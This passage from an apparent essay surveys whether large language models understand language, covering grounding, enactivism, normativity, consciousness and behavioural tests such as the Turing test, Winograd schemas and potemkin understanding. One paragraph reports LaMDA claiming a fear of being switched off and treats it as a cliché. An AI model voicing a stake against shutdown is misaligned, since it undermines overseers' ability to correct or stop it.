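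Later models have come closer to people on ratings, but not on a more open task. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and associations between words. They then measured whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same nouns. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did, and larger models did no better. When the researchers asked for ratings of words instead, the best model reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people.

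Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't draw on it as people do when they answer freely. That seems right, though the difference may partly reflect how companies tune chatbots. A model trained to sound like a helpful reference work and to avoid talking as if it had feelings will tend to give definitions.

These studies measure how closely models resemble people, which is only indirect evidence about meaning. Someone born without a sense of smell would presumably also rate "rose" unusually, but people would still say she knows what a rose is.

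### Harnad's robot

Harnad holds that a system's words are grounded only if it can interact with the things they refer to, so he would not accept better ratings as a substitute for dealing with roses. In the usual Turing test, which he calls T2, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. In T3, a robot also has to do everything a person can do with the things it talks about, however long it is tested. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with ChatGPT, he suggests that LLMs can do so much without grounding because of constraints built into human language that become visible at an enormous scale.

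In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a conversation with another chatbot, Harnad explains what the robot would gain. He defines a category as a set of things you have to treat in one way and not another, such as by approaching them, running away from them or calling them by a certain name. A child learns her first categories directly, by finding out which features matter, and these let her learn others from descriptions. So Harnad can accept that a blind person knows what "red" means.

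Harnad and colleagues reported in 2016 that the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others in a dictionary is about 1% of the total. On Harnad's own theory, a robot that had learned a thousand or so categories by seeing and handling things could therefore learn the rest from text. Its words would be grounded, even though it would fail T3 badly because it couldn't tie a shoelace or tell silk from nylon.

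This is the best reply to T3, which sets a much higher bar than Harnad's account of meaning requires. He dismisses a "hybrid" of robot and LLM as only a toddler robot with a dictionary, but a toddler's words do mean something to her. He also says that anything less than a complete match with human abilities is a mere fragment, like a chess program. That caution is sensible in a test, because designers can fake a fragment more easily than the whole. Requiring a complete match makes passing T3 good evidence of understanding, without making failure evidence that a system doesn't understand.

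Researchers also disagree about how much grounding explains meaning in people. Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that, until this is settled, a lack of grounding shouldn't automatically disqualify LLMs as models of the human mind. She proposes testing whether it makes them worse at predicting what people do, especially with concepts for which grounding should matter. The property-listing results suggest that it might, although those models failed on words like "justice", which people don't learn by handling objects.

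### Having something to lose

Harnad thinks a body matters because it connects words to things. Enactivists, who think minds arise from what living creatures do in their surroundings, add that a body gives a creature something to lose. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) describe a living body as precarious, because it is always breaking down and has to act to keep itself going. Eating relieves hunger, but finding food uses energy and brings new risks. Birhane and McGann see conversation as a way for people to manage similar tensions with one another. At a job interview, for example, the candidate has to answer the question, seem relaxed and avoid offending anyone, and each answer creates new expectations.

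On this view, language is an activity that people take part in, and a collection of text records only some of its traces. Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", in which people on heavily moderated websites change their wording to get past automatic filters, such as by writing "unalive" for "kill". A model can train on the new word once it is common, but it doesn't share the concern that led people to invent it, which was to talk about something important to them without losing their accounts.

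Birhane and McGann also compare a chatbot to a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The world never ends, but anything looks blurred if the player gets close enough. They support this with a 2023 conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly lost track of what was being discussed. Current models keep track of long conversations and can look up details, so the comparison no longer fits well. These improvements don't weaken the argument about having something at stake, because it didn't depend on chatbots making mistakes.

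Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, compare a language to a glove that countless speakers' hands have shaped and that now guides the movements of anyone who puts it on. In their view, an LLM's text looks as if a living hand were inside the glove, but the glove is empty and a machine is moving it. LaMDA, a Google model, wrote to an engineer that it had a deep fear of being switched off, and the engineer concluded that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues point out that a computer's fear of being switched off is a cliché, found in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so we should expect such a sentence from a system that recombines common patterns.

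This is a good reason to distrust what a model says about its feelings, but a weaker reason to deny that models understand anything. A network needs some internal method to recombine patterns usefully, and the arithmetic network that combined angles shows that the method can go well beyond stitching phrases together. Durt and colleagues themselves accept that text carries part of meaning, because it reflects part of how people use language.

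In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) respond to the claim that an agent needs something to lose by arguing that staying alive is just a very difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment. They are writing about intelligence, but the same reply can be made about meaning. If survival makes creatures clever because it is demanding, a sufficiently demanding goal in a digital environment could do the same. An enactivist will object that the digital agent wouldn't care about its goal. But caring about survival doesn't seem necessary for understanding a sentence. A patient who no longer minds whether she lives or dies still understands what the nurse is telling her. The enactivist could answer that she learned the language while things still mattered to her. The requirement would then be about her history, and the enactivist would need to argue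 that no other history could produce understanding.

Not all enactivists draw the same conclusion about LLMs. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, says that LLMs *do* language without understanding it. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a bricklayer trains a child to bring the right piece of stone when he shouts "slab!" or "block!". The child doesn't need to know that "slab" names a kind of thing. She only has to connect the sound with something she does, and after helping to build enough towers she may fetch the next piece before anyone asks. Wallis thinks that LLMs also complete familiar sequences of activity, or practices, and so have no grounding problem. But the child's sequences are made of things she has done, such as carrying a slab, while an LLM's are mostly made of words about what other people have done. Wallis doesn't explain how those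 words come to be grounded in the model's own activity. He admits that a model might recommend glue on pizza because it has never tasted glue.

### Being held to what you say

Wittgenstein's bricklayer can also tell the child that she has brought the wrong stone. Some philosophers think that this kind of correction makes words meaningful, and that a body matters only because people who correct one another happen to have bodies. According to Robert Brandom, someone who makes an assertion takes on a commitment. If an engineer says that a bridge is safe, other people can ask her for reasons, expect her to be willing to cross it, and stop trusting her if it collapses. People keep track of what each speaker has committed to and is entitled to say, much as players keep score in a game.

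In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that when people talk to an LLM, only the people decide whether an answer is right, and only they are responsible for what happens if they act on it. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a man who had relied on its chatbot's wrong answer about discounted fares for bereaved passengers. The airline's defence seemed to imply that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this.

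Fenoglio thinks better models still wouldn't understand what they write, because he treats understanding as a status within a practice, and models lack a position among people who hold one another to account. In his view, no test of a model's behaviour could show that it has such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system.

One reply is that LLMs can learn the relevant norms. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) attributes to Reto Gubelmann the view that words get their meanings from a community's norms for using them, and that a model can learn these norms from the traces they leave in text. This may be enough for a model's words to have their conventional meanings. Fenoglio can answer that learning a norm is different from being bound by it, just as an anthropologist can learn a village's marriage rules without being subject to them.

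A better reply is that the anthropologist does understand the rules, and her understanding seems to depend on her rather than on whether other people hold her to account. Many societies refused to accept enslaved people's testimony in court. This denied them a standing they should have had, but they still understood what they were saying.

Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people still held one another to their promises. They did, but AI agents can also check one another's work, ask for reasons and stop relying on an agent that is often wrong. He says conventions that emerge among models count as norms only if people accept them at some stage. It is hard to see why outsiders' acceptance should be decisive for the models if it wasn't decisive for the people in the courtroom. A better reason for doubt would be that a model loses nothing when another model stops trusting it, but that returns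 to the argument about having something to lose.

### Cameras, robots and agents

Models that take in images meet part of Harnad's requirement, since their states depend on light from actual objects. They may still not connect words with pictures as people do. People who have read about an eagle in the sky recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread, although the sentence didn't mention wings. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapts this kind of test for models trained on images and text. The models were sensitive to the colour or shape a sentence implied, but not to the size or orientation.

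Robot models add action. An early example is RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Developers took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work, with each movement written as a string of tokens. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal from a table of toys, it picked up the dinosaur. The link between "extinct" and dinosaurs presumably came from the web data, and the model used the word to deal correctly with an object in front of it. By Harnad's definition, this is at least the beginning of a category.

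Harnad would object that RT-2 learned words before it had an arm, whereas grounding has to start with sensing and acting. It isn't obvious why the order should matter. Suppose two robots can recognise, handle and describe all the same things, but one learned to talk first. Anyone who says that only the other robot's words mean anything needs a reason beyond what the robots can do, yet Harnad himself wants indistinguishable performance to be the criterion. The order could still matter in practice if a robot that starts with text learns to rely on what people usually say when it ought to look.

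Agents that use software tools can act without bodies. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent on a server that writes its own programs, uses files as memory and has to earn a certain amount of money online. It tries selling different services, sees which ones pay and does more of those. They argue that interacting with an environment that has consistent rules is enough for the agent to learn about cause and effect, even though the environment isn't physical.

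This seems most convincing for words about the environment itself. An agent that repairs software fixes broken files and leaves working ones alone, so it has a category in Harnad's sense. The usual objection that a model meets things only through descriptions is also unconvincing here, because a file is a string of symbols that the agent can read, change and run. The agent has no such contact with cats, so it might have direct grounding for "file" but only borrowed grounding for "cat", the reverse of a toddler. If Harnad is right that a small stock of grounded words can support the rest, we would need to know whether words like "file", "error" and "delete" are enough to define "cat". That seems unlikely, since no combination of them could convey what fur is like.

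### Would consciousness help?

Harnad suspects that a system may also have to be sentient, though he says he can't explain how anything comes to feel. To isolate this issue, *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) asks readers to imagine Z, a chatbot that does better than people at every task but supposedly has no experiences. The paper argues that readers who deny that Z understands must think consciousness is required, because nothing else distinguishes Z from a person. But Z is a chatbot, so it also lacks a body and a place among people who hold one another to account. Harnad, an enactivist and Fenoglio could all deny that Z understands for reasons unrelated to consciousness. A better test is the original philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that talks, cooks and keeps its promises but feels nothing.

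*Meaning and understanding in large language models* reports Søgaard's argument that understanding doesn't require consciousness, because people often understand language unconsciously. For instance, a driver may follow spoken directions while thinking about something else. This shows that a particular act of understanding needn't be conscious, but the driver learned what "left" means while she was awake and paying attention, so the example doesn't show that a creature that was never conscious of anything could understand.

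Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, asks instead whether consciousness would be enough for meaning. He imagines a man carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs that he can't read. The man is conscious and draws the signs on purpose. An Egyptologist could read the result, but it means nothing to him. So even a conscious LLM might not understand any of its own output.

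The argument works, but only against the crude view that a conscious being understands whatever symbols it produces. Searle's room already provided a counterexample to that view, since the man inside is conscious and doesn't understand Chinese. Someone who thinks consciousness matters is more likely to mean a particular experience, such as the one people have when a sentence in a foreign language suddenly makes sense. The copier doesn't have that experience, so he isn't a counterexample to this second view.

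According to Krzanowski, the copier has no commitment to what the signs say. If the copier draws the wrong one, he has made a poor copy, but he hasn't said anything false from his own point of view. Krzanowski thinks LLMs are in the same position because they optimise probabilities and not truth, which is the redescription fallacy again. He requires a system to have beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself, and to be able to respond to reasons and recognise its own mistakes. These requirements don't mention experience, so unless he adds another, a zombie that noticed it had misread a sign and corrected itself would meet them.

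## How can understanding be tested, and how do current models do?

Most tests of understanding look only at behaviour, because there is no agreed way to check whether a chatbot has experiences. Anyone can check whether it notices and corrects its mistakes by talking to it for long enough. The octopus's conversation about the bear was an imaginary test of behaviour, and Harnad's robot would face a very demanding one. Researchers have run several others, and models have passed some that seemed out of reach ten years ago. Critics have usually replied that passing didn't show what the test's designers had hoped.

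### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. He suggested that if judges can't tell them apart, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes.

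Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. Some models received only background facts and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

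| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

GPT-4.5's score doubled when its prompt told it to write less and pretend to know less. The prompt can't have doubled its grasp of English, so the score must depend heavily on how the model presents itself. The judges' most common strategy was small talk, and only about 12% of their conversations tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen accept that the game measures how humanlike a system seems, but they don't think style can fully explain the score, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person talking to the same judge.

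Judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so the score suggests that they noticed a difference and misread it. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. The test is still informative, since most judges recognized ELIZA as a program, and a program that couldn't follow a conversation would presumably have done no better. Passing shows that a model can keep up a short, coherent chat, and a longer game with expert judges would show more.

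### Trophies and suitcases

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a machine couldn't pass just by making good conversation. In 2011 he proposed asking what "it" refers to in pairs of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so Levesque thought a machine would need to know something about objects and containers to answer correctly. He named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a sentence of this kind in the 1970s.

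The best program in a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 several language models had scored above 90%. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, later co-wrote its history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

Some of the sentences were easier than their authors had realised. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" either removed or repaired. People remove trees and repair roofs, so a program that had only learned which words go together could get both right. Correct answers about the trophy and the suitcase are harder to explain this way. However, the original collection had fewer than 300 sentences, many of them widely published, so a high score was never strong evidence of general common sense.

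### Who deceived whom?

A more direct approach is to tell a model something and ask what follows from it. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, wrote 40 such questions. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. They used common verbs and no negation, so that anyone who understood English should do well.

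The final version of their paper, published in 2024, covers seven models, which they tested between December 2023 and February 2024. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, with 83% right. The researchers also tested 400 people, who got about 90% right and seldom changed their answers when they saw a question again. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

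Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same questions to 120 people. Half saw the statement and the question together and got 85% right. The others, who couldn't go back to the statement after they saw the question, got 73%. GPT-4's one-word answers were 81% correct, and the newer model o1 got everything right.

People who could reread the text did slightly better than GPT-4. They seem the fairer comparison, because a model can draw on the whole text while it answers, though Goldberg and colleagues think the version without rereading is the more natural test. Their criticism of the marking is stronger. In 40% of the items, the question was about an action that people usually return, such as kissing or hugging. If Mary kissed Alice, it is reasonable to think somebody also kissed Mary, but the expected answer was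 no. People made more mistakes on these items too. Two people re-marked the models' longer answers and judged that the original team had marked a quarter of them wrongly or ungenerously.

They also tested Llama 2 by measuring the probability it gave to the right and wrong answers, without asking it to reply. It gave the right answer a higher probability on every item, although it had scored only 66% in the original study. So the usual way of asking may have understated what it could do.

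Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, adapted the questions into eleven more languages. In English, people got 94% right, Grok-3 91%, GPT-4o 82% and DeepSeek-V3 75%. All three models exceeded 90% in Spanish, but in Japanese none scored above 59%, while people got 98%. These models are no longer among the best, so the pattern matters more than the figures. A person fluent in Spanish and Japanese who can work out who deceived whom in one language can do it in the other, but a model's good score in one language was poor evidence of how it would do in another.

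### Reading between the lines

Much of what people communicate goes beyond the conventional meaning of their words. Someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. In 2022 Laura Ruis and colleagues began testing models on exchanges like this one, and many did little better than guessing. They later tested GPT-4, which got about 82% right. When prompted to reason before answering, it matched the average person's score of 86%.

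Psychologists also use stories in which a reader must work out what the characters think or intend. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from a story comprehension test that the same research group had already given to people. Adults had scored 64% and adolescents 50%. GPT-4 scored 89% in German but 64% in English.

By the test's own standard, GPT-4 was at least as good as an ordinary adult at understanding people. But its scores in the two languages differ by as much as its German score differs from the adults' score. If the test measured only a grasp of other people's minds, switching languages shouldn't change the score so much for a model fluent in both. Something else must affect the score, such as the translation or how fully the model explains its answers.

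### What an exam takes for granted

Suppose a teacher gives her pupils 27 + 15 to test whether they can add. A pupil who can add writes 42. One who forgets to carry writes 32, and one who writes down the total of each column gives 312. If these were the only mistakes children made in addition, that one sum would be enough to show who could add.

Now suppose that a machine has memorised the answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. It also writes 42, so it passes the test without being able to add. It has no answer to 127 + 15, but the test misses this because it was designed to catch children's mistakes. A second machine adds perfectly but fails because it writes "forty-two" and the marking program accepts only digits.

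*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) expresses the assumption behind such tests mathematically. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations people could have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that nobody with an interpretation in F_h can answer correctly unless that interpretation is f*. The sum 27 + 15 was a keystone for the imaginary pupils.

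An exam that works for people also works for models if the set of ways models might interpret a concept, F_l, is the same as the set for people, F_h. This condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the exam still works if models misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, as long as none of those misunderstandings lets a model pass. When such a misunderstanding does let a model pass, Mancoridis and colleagues say that the model has *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

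Experiments with difficult sentences show how far models' mistakes overlap with people's. *Garden-path* sentences lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "While the boy washed the dog barked", readers can easily think that the boy washed the dog. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that models also struggle with such sentences, and that stronger models resemble people more closely. The best model, o1-preview, got 78% right.

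Other sentences are hard because a reader has to keep several unfinished clauses in mind, as in "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that people answered only 32% of questions about one such structure correctly, while GPT-5 got 98%. GPT-5 averaged only 47% on four kinds of garden-path sentence, where people averaged 26%.

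These differences make sense, since attention gives a model access to every earlier word. It doesn't have to hold half a sentence in memory, but a sentence can still mislead it. Researchers therefore can't assume in general that models do or don't make human mistakes, and have to check for each kind of question.

### Defining without applying

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones to look for potemkins. A person who can clearly define a haiku can normally recognise one, write one and repair a faulty one. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

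The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The first figure is on a scale where 1 means guessing, so 0.55 means about 27% of answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

This is good evidence that we can infer less from a correct definition when it comes from one of these models than when it comes from a person. It is weaker evidence that the models didn't understand the concepts. A model receives words as tokens, which don't directly show how the words sound, so a failure to rhyme may be like the second machine's failure to write digits. Someone deaf from birth could understand what rhyme is and still choose words that don't rhyme. This explanation doesn't cover the errors in game theory. But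 people who know what a concept means also make mistakes when they use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues compared the models with people only by picking out errors that they thought no person would make. Without a human error rate, we can't tell how much of the 0.40 is peculiar to models.

A second experiment tested whether the models agreed with themselves. Each model produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later judged in a fresh conversation whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04. So this kind of inconsistency doesn't seem to be inherent to language models.

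Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to newer models and to rules that could not be looked up by name. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule has changed them, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models also had to write a program for the rule, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

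The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles. They succeeded at all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way. MiniMax M2.5 solved more of the ordinary puzzles than Kimi K2.5 (73% to 63%), but Kimi was better at using the rules, succeeding at all five tasks almost twice as often.

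Beger and colleagues also report that when a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake on another task, the mistake agreed with the program only 21% of the time. They treat this as direct evidence of a potemkin. The low figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct rule. It would be more informative to know how often people who have worked out the rule make such mistakes. On 50 new puzzles, the models succeeded at all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time, but the researchers had checked only that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way. They also gave most of the models little time to reason, and stronger models have since appeared.

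### Proofs that nobody had written

Despite failures like these, AI has also produced results that no person had achieved. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement in theoretical computer science that had been an open question since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs that month in a blog post called "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". Lance Fortnow, also a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in a post called "VP ≠ VNP" that the result was, "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

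The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a grid with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that, for ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

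Two of the usual objections to a good performance don't apply here. The models can't have copied the proofs, because there were none to copy. And no sympathetic reader supplied the missing meaning, as A supposedly did for the octopus's reply about the catapult, because Lean checks proofs without guessing what an author probably meant.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so the fact that Lean checks the proof without understanding it doesn't show that a model could find it without understanding. There are far too many possible strings to try in turn, so whatever finds a proof needs a good idea of which steps are worth taking. In mathematics, this is a large part of what people mean by understanding. Mathematics is also where a lack of grounding matters least, because terms like "permanent" and "prime number" can be defined entirely in mathematical terms, so success at finding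 proofs is much weaker evidence that a model understands "fur".

### The case from performance

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever go much further. They argue that chatbots understand, believe, know and intend things, and that ordinary observation is enough to show it. As Stone and Stojnić quote them, ChatGPT is "on par with humans" as an agent. Their argument goes roughly like this:

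1. ChatGPT answers questions, summarises documents and suggests plans. These are plain descriptions of what it does, not metaphors.
2. Such activities are connected to mental states. Someone who answers a question well understands it and knows the answer, and knowing something involves believing it.
3. So ChatGPT understands, knows and believes things.

Cappelen and Dever start from observations of ChatGPT rather than a theory of the mind, because they think we have more reason to trust the observations. They regard "it is just predicting words" as no better an objection than "a brain is just cells firing". They give little weight to hallucinations and bad reasoning, since people also make things up and reason badly but still have minds. When critics say ChatGPT lacks something it needs, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever reply that it either has this or doesn't need it, often by pointing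 to people who manage without. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, also sets aside what he calls phenomenal consciousness, the experience of being someone. He compares saying that a model thinks with saying that a forklift lifts. Only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts because it isn't alive. He thinks the choice of words matters because people who say that AI can't really think often infer that it will never discover anything or reason through an unfamiliar case. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that this inference was wrong. Someone could accept that and still use "think" only for conscious beings, but then saying that a model doesn't think would imply little about what it can do.

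The weak point in Cappelen and Dever's argument is step 2. Like the teacher's exam, it relies on something we learned from dealing with people, that someone who answers well usually understands. The potemkin results cast doubt on a similar connection, between explaining a concept and being able to use it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the connection is part of what "answering" means, not something learned from experience. But then a sceptic will deny step 1 and say that ChatGPT produces answers only in the sense that a ticket machine does.

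Those who think language models understand can make a more modest claim, that understanding is the best explanation of so many varied successes. This claim doesn't depend on the connection between any single success and understanding. Each new kind of success makes it more plausible, and failures can count against it.

### The machine with every answer written down

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any Turing test of a fixed length without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. Its replies would be as good as its programmers could make them, but Block held that the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

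Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge could choose from only 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, 20 turns would allow 10⁶⁰ different sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If intelligent behaviour were all there is to intelligence, the machine would be intelligent, but he thought it obviously wasn't.

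A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers on Leiter Reports, raised the same objection to defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost every cognitive task that a person can do. Defenders of AI often answer that behaviour is also our only evidence that other people are intelligent, so demanding more from a machine is prejudice. The commenter replied that we also know other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, which is relevant evidence. In the same way, a shopper can recognise an apple at a glance unless she knows that somebody has been filling the shops with imitations.

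That is a fair reason to want better evidence about a machine than about a person. Behaviour can still be useful evidence, because we can test a model on problems that nobody could have prepared for. We can also examine how it works inside. A look-up table can't contain a proof that its makers didn't know, and an LLM has far too few weights to store a reply to every possible conversation. So Block's machine refutes the idea that good behaviour *is* understanding, but it is a much weaker objection to treating an LLM's behaviour as evidence of understanding, because we know that LLMs don't work by looking up stored replies.

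Sceptics sometimes say instead that models only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. Another commenter in the same discussion replied that interpolation is hard to define for an LLM, because a text can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the examples in some respect. The commenter found it more useful to ask which procedures a model follows and whether it has a coherent model of the subject. Studies of circuits and world models try to answer those questions by examining the model's internals.

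### Which test for which account?

Block's argument fits a distinction that Chen and colleagues make in their survey of machine understanding. Understanding can consist in scoring well on a test, or the score can be evidence of something else. They imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety, each with a different kind of evidence.

| What the scientist thinks matters | Evidence about whether the system understands anxiety |
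|---|---|
| An internal model | Its layers represent the main features of anxiety |
| Ability | It does very well on tests about anxiety |
| The right history | Its training and its dealings with the world connect it to anxiety |
| Experience | It has felt anxious, or has some experience like it |

Only the second scientist can treat a test score as settling whether a model understands, and even that scientist has to decide which scores count. Chen and colleagues return to their two programs for falling objects, LOOK-UP and EQUATION. When a time isn't in LOOK-UP's table, EQUATION gives a good answer and LOOK-UP gives none. The potemkin tests apply the same idea to concepts by asking the model to use a concept in a way its first answer didn't require.

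People who treat an internal model as evidence of understanding can't rely on it alone either. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. We would hesitate to say she understands the law. This is one reason researchers edit models' internal states as well as read them.

A system's history also matters. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex. Another woman, also called Alex, is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If we want to say that it understands only the first Alex, we would have to look at the records of whom it had talked to, because no test of its answers or study of its internals could show the difference.

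People easily confuse these kinds of evidence when they interpret professional exams. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. When a law graduate does that, we also assume that she has relevant experience and can handle cases unlike those in the exam. The exam doesn't test for these directly, because law graduates who score well usually have both. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges, because the models train on written opinions and miss the unwritten reasons behind many decisions.

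The right test depends on why someone is asking. A hospital considering letting a chatbot prescribe drugs for anxiety needs to know above all how well it performs, including with patients unlike any in the exam. A patient who wants to talk to someone who knows what a panic attack is like is asking about experience, which the exam doesn't test.
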